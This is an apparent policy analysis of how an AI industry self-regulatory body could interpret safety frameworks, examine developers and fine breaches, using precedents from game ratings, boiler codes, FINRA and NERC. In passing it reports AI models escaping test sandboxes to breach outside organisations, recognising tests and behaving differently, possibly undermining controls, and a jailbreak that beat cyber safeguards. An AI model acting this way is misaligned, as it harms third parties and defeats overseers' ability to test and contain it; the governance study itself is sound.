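The fall is a little smaller than it looks, because the 2012 survey covered only chains. In 2005 national sellers sold the games to 35 per cent of the children, and local and regional ones to 63 per cent, so the fairest comparison is roughly 35 per cent in 2005 with 13 per cent in 2012. Digital Trends also notes that a campaign group found in 2007 that children could buy the games about half the time. Even so, the improvement at the chains is large, and a public agency with no stake in the industry measured it.

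Breaches were easy to detect, but that does not fully explain why shops complied with the games scheme. Anyone could send a teenager to a shop to try to buy a game, and the FTC published results for named retailers. FTC (2008) praised GameStop for refusing 94 per cent of its young shoppers. But the FTC ran the same test on films and music. In 2012, it found that 47 per cent of children could buy music with a warning label. Target refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but let 51 per cent of children buy R-rated DVDs. Since these were the same shops, something about the games scheme must have made the difference.

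The retailers' involvement is a likely explanation. Nine companies with about 90 per cent of American game sales belonged to a council run by the ESRB, which sent mystery shoppers into stores twice a year. Retailers also had power over publishers, because the big chains generally refused to stock games that were unrated or rated for adults only. In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB changed the game's rating to adults only, the chains took it off their shelves, and the publisher had to produce a new version. The ESRB could also fine publishers that concealed content, so it had all four powers over publishers. It had no legal power over shops, but the few chains that made most of the sales cooperated voluntarily.

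Legislation was a threat throughout these years. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to children, and Kotaku reported in 2008 that two members of Congress had proposed fines of $5,000 for shops that ignored the ratings. The threat receded in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's law as a breach of free speech. A year later the shops were refusing as many children as before. They may have kept their promises because checking a customer's age takes little effort once the staff have the habit.

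Cloud companies that sell access to AI models could do what the game shops did and refuse any model that had not passed an agreed test. But some of the biggest, including Google and Microsoft, would be refusing their own models or those of companies they invest in. Refusing a model would also cost much more than losing a game sale.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Jennifer Nash, a researcher on environmental codes, found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Anyone who compared chemical companies with furniture makers might therefore blame Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, for the dangers that led the industry to create it.

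Comparing an industry before and after a disaster produces the opposite mistake, overstating the industry body's effect. Suppose an industry has ten serious accidents in a normal year. One year, by bad luck, it has 20 and sets up a body to restore its reputation. The next year it has ten again. The body appears to have halved the number of accidents, even if it has done nothing. Governments and journalists also watch an industry more closely after a disaster, so its conduct may really improve for reasons unrelated to the body.

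The studies of Responsible Care avoid both mistakes by comparing members with non-members in the same industry over the same years, and the better ones also correct for which firms chose to join. This method requires enough non-members, so it would not work for the nuclear Institute, which every operator joined. The evidence on the British press and the accountants is also biased because it comes mostly from inquiries that followed a scandal, so it tends to miss cases where a self-regulatory body prevented one.

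SAFA would be harder to evaluate than Responsible Care because its founders would all join at once and only a few comparable developers would remain outside. Researchers could still follow each company over time, but only if developers began reporting their models' failures before joining, as chemical plants had reported their emissions.

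## Who decides what the body's rules mean?

Nobody can check whether a developer keeps its safety promises until someone decides what they mean. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a programming model, shows how much room those words leave for interpretation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government office that tests models, took about ten hours to write a message that got past the safeguards against cyberattacks. The message worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still considered the remaining risk acceptable, because it expected such attacks to be hard to discover and its monitoring to catch users who succeeded. OpenAI made this judgement itself, and a stricter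 judge might have found the same safeguards inadequate.

Every regulator has to deal with vague terms. Financial regulators have decades of decided cases on terms like "fair price", but AI has almost none. Each frontier developer also writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the same phrase can require different things at two companies, or at one company from one month to the next.

### Guidance, answers and decided cases

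A self-regulatory body can settle the meaning of a rule by publishing guidance for everyone, answering a member's question or deciding a case.

Guidance suits questions that many developers share, such as how long a safeguard should withstand attack by expert testers. Anyone should be able to ask for it, including researchers and small companies, because the answer need not reveal any developer's secrets. The body's staff would publish a draft, collect comments and issue the final text. A developer that thought the guidance went beyond the rule could appeal to the supervising agency. In a voluntary body, it could only appeal to the board or leave.

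A binding answer helps a developer that has an unusual problem and a scheduled release. The developer asks whether its plan complies, and can rely on the answer if it described the facts honestly. Staff with no ties to any developer should answer by a fixed deadline. The developer and any competitor harmed by the answer should be able to appeal to independent members of the board. The main weakness is that a developer may ask only when it expects a favorable answer.

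A decided case begins with a complaint or an examiner's finding. A panel hears the evidence and explains how it reads the rule, and later panels follow that reading unless they have a good reason not to. Thomas would let a developer appeal the first decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. He would also have most disputes end in settlements aimed at fixing the problem and reserve formal rulings for rare cases. That makes sense in a small industry, but it would produce few precedents unless the body published the reasoning behind its settlements.

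### Where interpretation stops

A body that interprets its own rules can use interpretation to change them, bypassing the agency that is supposed to approve changes. SEC Rule 19b-4 is meant to prevent this. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an interpretation by a body such as FINRA counts as a proposed rule change unless it is "reasonably and fairly implied" by an existing rule or concerns only the body's administration.

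Suppose an AI rule requires "adequate testing" before release. The body could probably announce that this includes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, since nobody could learn much about the safeguards otherwise. But if it announced that adequate testing takes at least 60 days, it would have to send that to the agency as a rule change, because no reader could have inferred that number from the rule.

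The SEC's check is weaker than it sounds. The private body first decides whether an existing rule implies its reading, and if it thinks so, it files nothing. The SEC has explained that even when the body does file an interpretation of an existing rule, it can take effect immediately. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations also refers to statements made to a group or category of firms, so a private letter to one firm might fall outside it.

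NERC, the electricity grid's self-regulatory body, has a stricter procedure. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) allows an interpretation to clarify the words of a standard but not to change its scope. Any organisation directly and materially affected by the grid's reliability may request an interpretation. A committee accepts or rejects the request, and must explain a rejection in writing within ten business days. It can reject a request if the standard's meaning is already plain, or if the organisation is seeking approval for a particular way of complying, which NERC's compliance staff handle. NERC may also reject a request that identifies a gap in a standard, because closing the gap would require a new or revised standard.

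If the committee accepts the request, a team of experts drafts an answer. The industry has 45 days to comment and votes during the last ten days. Approval requires two-thirds of the vote, weighted by industry segment. NERC's board must then adopt the interpretation, which takes effect only when the government approves it. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Electric Reliability Organization Interpretations of Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination* (2011) approved an interpretation about automatic protection equipment that had lost one of its communication channels. The equipment's owner had to report the fault to the operators of neighbouring systems if they asked, and in some circumstances even if they did not. Anyone harmed by the process can appeal within NERC about the procedure, but not about the technical content.

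An AI body could copy NERC's limit but would need a faster timetable. OpenAI's testers began attacking the safeguards on one model in December 2025 and finished on another in January. The company launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. A 45-day comment period could easily outlast the model that prompted it. A vote would also work badly among so few companies. If five members had equal votes, a two-thirds majority would take four, so any two developers could block an interpretation they disliked.

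### The boiler code case

The best-known abuse of private interpretation involved a boiler code, and the Supreme Court of the United States described it in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit, published over 400 technical codes and relied heavily on volunteers from industry and government. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers.

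A boiler can overheat or explode if its water falls too low. The code therefore required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not trigger it unnecessarily. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

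John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code, and worded it to get an unfavourable answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as usual, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He did not have to consult the subcommittee, because he treated his answer as "unofficial". The answer went out on the society's stationery, signed by an employee who had not checked it.

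The letter warned that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This was misleading, because a device placed high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, suggested part of the reply. The society conceded in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but many customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, the society investigated, concluded that its officials had acted properly and praised James. His role in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

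Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, but had to sell its business for salvage value before the trial. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. The society did not settle, arguing that it was not responsible for volunteers who had acted for their own benefit. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The majority reasoned that the letter had harmed Hydrolevel because it carried the society's reputation, and that the society could best prevent such abuses. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did.

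The dissenting judges objected that the society received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. Hoke (2011), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, puts the eventual judgment at $4.5 million. The Court did not decide how the law would treat an honest interpretation with a reasonable safety purpose.

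An AI body could prevent most of this with strict rules on recusal. Nobody who has helped to write a question, or whose employer could gain from the answer, should help to answer it or review a complaint about the answer. Disclosure should cover investments as well as jobs. Hardin's employer belonged to a conglomerate that bought McDonnell & Miller within the year, and some AI developers already invest in others. People who ask questions should have to say whom they represent and whether they have a competitor in mind. That competitor should be able to comment before the body answers. No single official should be able to send an "unofficial" reply.

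Publication would catch some of the mistakes that remained. After the scandal, the society began publishing its written technical questions and its interpretations. In a few cases, the review before publication revealed errors, which the society corrected. Hoke adds that standards organisations now emphasise consensus on interpretations as well as on standards. An AI body could publish its reasoning in general terms straight away and identify the model after release. It could not publish every detail, because an answer about an unreleased model might expose a trade secret or a security weakness.

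### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises in its framework to put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, describes safeguards against misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. The dispute was about different safeguards, meant to protect against a model that deceived people or sabotaged safety research on its own initiative.

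The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards even though its framework required them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI violated the law as well as its own framework.

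OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said this model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had already set out that reading before the complaint, in the system card on the day of release. But in the same note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it could suggest the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

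Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Some evidence in the system card points towards autonomy. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, and CAISI found that it was still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But when Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage cyberattacks, it solved none of the challenges.

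OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that rating out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous. An outside interpreter would have had to decide whether the framework allowed this difference, and that decision could have settled the case.

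Published guidance could have resolved the issue for every developer in advance only if somebody had noticed it, and OpenAI said it had only recently realised that its wording was ambiguous. Guidance would have been more useful after the dispute, to settle the wording's meaning for later models.

A binding answer would have suited the problem best. OpenAI could have shown its test results to the body's staff in January and asked whether it needed the extra safeguards. If the answer was yes, it could have added them or delayed the launch. It already monitored its employees' use of the model, but it acknowledged that this monitoring ran too late to prevent harm. However, OpenAI might not have asked if it was confident in its own reading. The body could reduce this risk by letting groups such as the Midas Project ask about published frameworks, though a requirement like NERC's that the person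 asking be directly affected might exclude them.

A case before a panel would have begun with a complaint after the release, as the real dispute did. The panel would have had to choose between what OpenAI meant and what a reasonable reader would have understood. If intention decided the matter, a developer could excuse many breaches by explaining what it had meant to write. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. The same approach would suit safety frameworks, because developers choose the words and the public has to rely on them. A panel could still decline to punish a company that had followed a plausible reading in good faith. By the summer OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6, so a ruling after several appeals would have mattered mostly as a precedent.

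The limits on interpretation would have made OpenAI's position harder to defend, because its reading makes the safeguards depend on an extra condition. Under the SEC's test, that reading would be acceptable only if the existing text fairly implied the condition, and OpenAI's admission about the impression the text could give counts against this. NERC's test would forbid an interpretation that narrowed a requirement as well as one that widened it. If the condition was not already in the framework, OpenAI should have amended the framework before releasing the model.

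### When a company rewrites its promises

Amending the safety plan shortly before the launch would have been easy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own policy and dropped a guarantee covering new models.

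Suppose a developer starts training a model in January under a promise not to release it without adequate safeguards. It deletes the promise in February and releases the model without them in March. The release breaks the January policy but complies with the policy in force in March.

If the January version applied throughout, the developer could not escape a promise at the last minute, but it might also have to keep using a test it had since found useless. If only the March version applied, the promise would protect nobody once it became inconvenient. A reasonable compromise would be to judge each action by the policy in force at the time. A developer could tighten its policy immediately but would have to announce any relaxation several weeks ahead, with reasons. Models already in training would stay under the old promise unless the body agreed to release them.

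The body would then have to decide which changes were relaxations. Some would be hard to classify because they removed a fixed limit but added a better test. The body would also have to avoid slowing improvements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of a months-long breakout by its agents that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

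A notice period can delay the removal of a promise but cannot prevent it. To prevent it, the body needs minimum rules of its own that no developer can edit. Until Google's FARO had such rules, its members could lower the standard that auditors held them to by editing their own frameworks.

SAFA's planned work on the laboratories' existing commitments, which 李 reported, could address part of this problem. For a promise of adequate safeguards against cyberattacks, SAFA might give outside testers 100 hours and require that no single method of attack succeed on more than a set share of forbidden requests. It would then be clear whether the British testers' ten-hour success against GPT-5.3-Codex broke the promise. SAFA would have to revise the numbers as attacks improved, and keep the broader promise in force so that developers could not just prepare for the test.

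SAFA would have no supervising agency to overrule an interpretation that weakened a promise. Recusal would not fully prevent such interpretations. If Anthropic stepped aside while OpenAI and Google interpreted one of its promises, all three would still have a reason to prefer a lenient reading, because the precedent might later apply to OpenAI and Google. The people who interpret the promises would therefore have to be independent of all three companies.

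## How would the body find and punish breaches?

A clear rule achieves little if the body cannot find out who is breaking it. The companies hold nearly all the evidence, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that outsiders currently see it only at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A self-regulatory body would need a permanent right of access. It would also need several ways of using that right, because each detection method misses some breaches.

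### Scheduled audits and tests

The simplest method is to review a company's documents at fixed intervals, which can expose bad reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A careful reader can find faults like these but is much less likely to notice what a company has left out.

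Examiners can check the documents by testing the model itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's plan for federal regulation, explains why a regulator needs both tests and inspections. A test can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did not respond, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.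 Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports it, because it happened well before there was a final version to test.

Models that recognise tests are especially hard to examine, because a good result proves little. The examiner can make the test look more like ordinary work, or study how the model behaved during ordinary work. Both require access to the company's own systems.

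### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access that Anthropic's employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture for this work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it.

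The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that in October six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

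A separate METR study shows how much more an outsider can learn with this kind of access. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Checks done only before public release would not yet have covered any of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

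The public cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a self-regulatory body's examiners, who would have to decide whether the company had broken a rule.

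OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

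This access is narrower than what Anthropic gave METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started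 it voluntarily, but concluded, correctly on the published terms, that it did not meet Altman's promise.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those banks, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A self-regulatory body could assign evaluators to companies, pay them from members' dues and move them every few years, so that no evaluator depended on one developer's goodwill.

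### Logs, staff and rivals

If a model behaves well in tests, an embedded evaluator's best evidence about it is probably the company's logs of what it did in ordinary use. The logs also cover internal models if the company monitors them. But there are far too many records for anyone to read, so examiners have to search them with software and can miss behaviour they did not think to look for. A log may also show what a model did but not why. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of Apollo's questions at OpenAI is whether a model's recorded reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its controls. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, told AP that it was becoming harder to understand why models act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

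Employees can report things that no log contains, such as a manager's decision to skip a test before a launch. The engineers at Peach Bottom found the sleeping operators when two sets of inspectors had not. But employees depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares, and most of them see only their own part of the work. They need a confidential way to reach the body and legal protection if they use it.

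Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits the use of such reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. The arrangement protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence against it. A self-regulatory body should at least be able to open an investigation on an employee's word, as the government could under ARI's plan.

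Thomas would also have each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee and could warn the body's board directly. The body could require those who sign off on safety tests to hold its licence. An officer who lost their job for refusing to sign would still have a credential that other developers recognised.

Rivals can test one another's public models and may notice when a competitor releases one suspiciously quickly. But they cannot see a competitor's internal models, and they may complain mainly to delay a launch, so their complaints are more useful as a reason to investigate than as evidence. They may also keep quiet about a breach that benefits them all, as the Nasdaq case showed.

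### A fault that several companies share

An examiner who inspects several companies can notice a pattern that no single company would see. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also during a test. The details differed, but in both cases the company's test environment failed to contain its models.

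If examiners had found Anthropic's problem in April, they could have asked every member to check its test environments before running more cybersecurity tests. OpenAI might then have found its own weakness before July.

Companies can learn of faults sooner if they share warnings. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five companies have the same fault and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it in any quarter. A company on its own would take ten quarters, or two and a half years, to notice it on average. If the first company to notice warns the others at once, the chance that somebody notices in a given quarter is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the average wait falls to about seven months.

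METR already does some of this work. It investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and by October it was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide. But these investigations began after the damage was done. A self-regulatory body could inspect test environments routinely and, when it found a fault, warn all its members without naming the company involved.

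### From a finding to a penalty

In Thomas's design, the enforcement staff who audit developers are separate from the technical staff who design the tests. Developers would lend engineers to the committees that draft the technical rules, so the separation helps keep one company's employees out of an investigation of another.

If a developer contests a finding, it and the body try to agree on a repair before formal adjudication and appeals. This order makes sense when a company has made an honest mistake, because repairing a weak safeguard is more urgent than deciding whom to blame. But a developer could use the negotiations to keep selling a dangerous model.

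ARI would remove that incentive by making a company stop further development or deployment while it and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Developers would then have good reason to settle quickly. However, an examiner's mistake could cost a company months of sales, so a private body would do better to reserve the automatic stop for the most dangerous capabilities.

Thomas also divides the penalties between the industry body and the government agency supervising it. In April he would have let the body suspend models and fine developers. By July he had given suspensions and substantial fines to the agency and left the body with lighter measures, such as extra tests. He expects this division to emerge on its own, because the agency would have too little money and staff to pursue minor cases. The agency could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

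The ladder below follows his July division and adds some steps that he does not discuss.

| Sanction | Example of a breach | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | A borderline result on a safety test | The body |
| Stricter monitoring | Several minor breaches | The body |
| Published finding | Missing an agreed deadline for a repair | The body |
| Small fine | Incomplete records | The body |
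| Large fine | Releasing a model without the required tests | The agency |
| Suspension of a model | Selling a model with seriously inadequate safeguards | The agency |
| Ban on new releases | Hiding evidence from examiners | The agency |
| Expulsion | Persistent refusal to obey the rules | The body, with the agency's approval |

A body can start with a heavier sanction for a serious or deliberate breach. Without a supervising agency, SAFA would lack several of the heavier sanctions unless its members agreed by contract to accept them. It could be left with no sanction between a small fine and expulsion.

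### How large must a fine be?

In the earlier example of five firms, a firm that skipped the precaution gained 60, so the expected penalty had to exceed 60. If the body catches 30 per cent of breaches, the fine must exceed 200, because a 30 per cent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 60. In general, if *g* is the gain from a breach and *p* is the probability of getting caught, the fine must exceed *g*/*p*.

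Now suppose the precaution is a long safety test, and skipping it lets a firm release its model before its rivals. If being first is worth another 3,000, the firm gains 3,060 from the breach, and the fine must exceed 10,200 to deter it.

| Share of breaches caught | Minimum fine if the gain is 60 | Minimum fine if the gain is 3,060 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30,600 |
| 30% | 200 | 10,200 |
| 60% | 100 | 5,100 |
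| 90% | 67 | 3,400 |

A firm worth 5,000 cannot pay 10,200, so at a 30 per cent detection rate no fine will deter it. The body could also take away the firm's lead by suspending the model. Suppose it does this early enough to wipe out the whole 3,000 whenever it catches the firm. The firm still keeps its lead in the other 70 per cent of cases, so the fine must exceed 7,200, which is still more than the firm is worth. But if the body catches 80 per cent of breaches and suspends the model each time, a fine of just over 825 is enough. When a lead is this valuable, a body should spend heavily on finding breaches before release.

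Nobody knows what the detection rate for AI would be, because nobody can count the breaches that examiners miss. A body could roughly estimate it by having a second team re-examine some of the companies the first team had passed. For a similar reason, ARI would have government examiners keep doing a share of the work, so they could compare their findings with private auditors' findings.

A fine can also discourage a firm from admitting a breach. Suppose the fine is 300 and the detection rate is still 30 per cent. A firm that stays quiet about a breach worth 60 faces an expected fine of 90. If the fine for a firm that confesses is 75, confessing costs less than staying quiet, but still leaves the firm 15 worse off than if it had obeyed the rule. A full pardon would go too far, because the firm could break the rule, confess and keep its 60.

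### Why expulsion is a weak threat

An expelled FINRA member loses its business, but a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body would keep its models, customers and engineers. It would also stop paying dues and no longer have to admit the body's examiners, so the body would know least about the company it had most reason to watch. The remaining members would have to compete with a rival that didn't have to follow the rules, and some of them might leave too.

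A member that faces a serious penalty can therefore threaten to resign, unless membership is worth more to it than the fine.

Each member could deposit money with the body and agree by contract to forfeit it on leaving. In the five-firm example, a deposit of 250 would make paying a fine of 200 cheaper than resigning, but a deposit large enough to secure payment of a 10,200 fine would be impractical. Business customers could add pressure by reserving the right to cancel their contracts with any developer the body expelled. Large customers such as banks might want that right anyway, because a failure in their supplier's model could harm their own customers.

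Insurers could make membership a condition of cover, but the threat would be modest while developers could buy only limited cover against a catastrophe.

Cloud companies have more power, since many customers use AI models through them. Thomas proposes that Congress forbid cloud companies from offering a foreign company's model unless the body has certified that it meets American rules. If a similar ban covered the models of expelled American developers, those developers would lose many business customers. Without such a law, cloud companies would have to act voluntarily, and some of them compete with the developers or invest in them. Rivals that agreed to cut off a competitor could also face an antitrust case.

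Federal purchasing raises fewer problems of that kind. If the government bought only from developers in good standing, it could make expulsion expensive for any company that wanted its business, but it would have to give up an expelled developer's models, which its agencies might already rely on. If officials made an exception for the first important supplier, other suppliers would have reason to expect one too.

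Public authorities can also act without an industry body. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies for breaking the public promises they made in the White House accord. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that resigned from SAFA would still face such lawsuits. But the Commission's power over broken promises would be less useful against a company that openly withdrew its promise before breaking it.

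### Judging a rival

In a body with five members, the other four would be the accused company's main competitors. They would gain customers if the body suspended the company's model, so they might be too harsh. They might also be too lenient, as the large accounting firms seem to have been when they reviewed one another's work.

FINRA can appoint people from the industry to its hearing panels because it has thousands of member firms. An AI body should keep all developers' employees off its panels. Rivals' engineers could still give technical evidence, as long as the accused company could question them.

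Fines should not reduce the other members' dues. If they did, a fine of 200 would save each of the four rivals 50. The body could spend the money on independent safety research instead.

Finding qualified panellists would be difficult because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Former employees would need to sell their shares and wait a year or two before hearing a case. The body would probably have too few serious cases to keep a permanent panel busy, so it could instead keep a list of perhaps 20 lawyers, academics and retired engineers. Choosing three of them by lot for each case would prevent a developer from knowing in advance whose favour to seek.

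## What should the body have to report to public regulators?

An industry body would learn things the government does not know. Its examiners might find a developer selling a model that has not undergone the required tests, and a panel could settle the matter in private. Three separate duties determine how much a public regulator hears about such cases.

In a member's report, a developer tells the body about its own breaches. In a referral, the body tells a public regulator about a suspected breach by a member. In an incident report, the government learns of a dangerous event, usually directly from the developer, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

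An Australian case shows why the duty to refer suspected breaches should be separate from the duty to report incidents. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* notes that it is unclear whether this broke any Australian law. A duty to refer suspected breaches might therefore not have covered the event, while a duty to report incidents would have. If a developer skips a required test and nothing goes wrong, only the duty to refer breaches would apply.

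### What sets off a report

Anyone drafting a referral duty has to choose its trigger, deadline, recipient, content, degree of confidentiality and penalty for failing to report. The trigger could be a suspicion, some evidence or a formal finding. It matters most because the other terms have no effect until the duty is triggered.

Brokers must report some of their own violations to FINRA. Under FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements*, a firm has 30 calendar days to report after it "has concluded or reasonably should have concluded" that it or one of its people broke the securities laws or certain related rules. Because of the words "reasonably should have", a firm can't escape the duty by avoiding a conclusion. A note to the rule narrows the duty considerably, because FINRA expects a firm to report its own violations only if they have a widespread or potentially widespread impact, or come from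 a material failure of its systems that involves numerous customers, multiple errors or significant sums. Some other events leave less room for judgement. For example, a firm must report a customer's written complaint of theft or forgery whether or not it believes the complaint.

FINRA's own statutory duty to report to the SEC starts much later. Section 19(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a self-regulatory body to notify the SEC promptly after it imposes a final disciplinary sanction. In practice FINRA also reports suspicions, such as possible insider trading by people it does not regulate. But the SEC cannot learn from sanction notices about cases the body never brought. The NASD could have filed every notice on time while ignoring the Nasdaq dealers' quotes.

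The electricity grid has a better rule. US federal regulations in the eCFR require NERC and its regional bodies to report promptly to their supervisor, FERC, any violation that a utility has self-reported, any investigation of an actual or alleged violation, and how the matter ended. FERC therefore hears about a case near its beginning and again at its end, and can ask questions if nothing happens in between.

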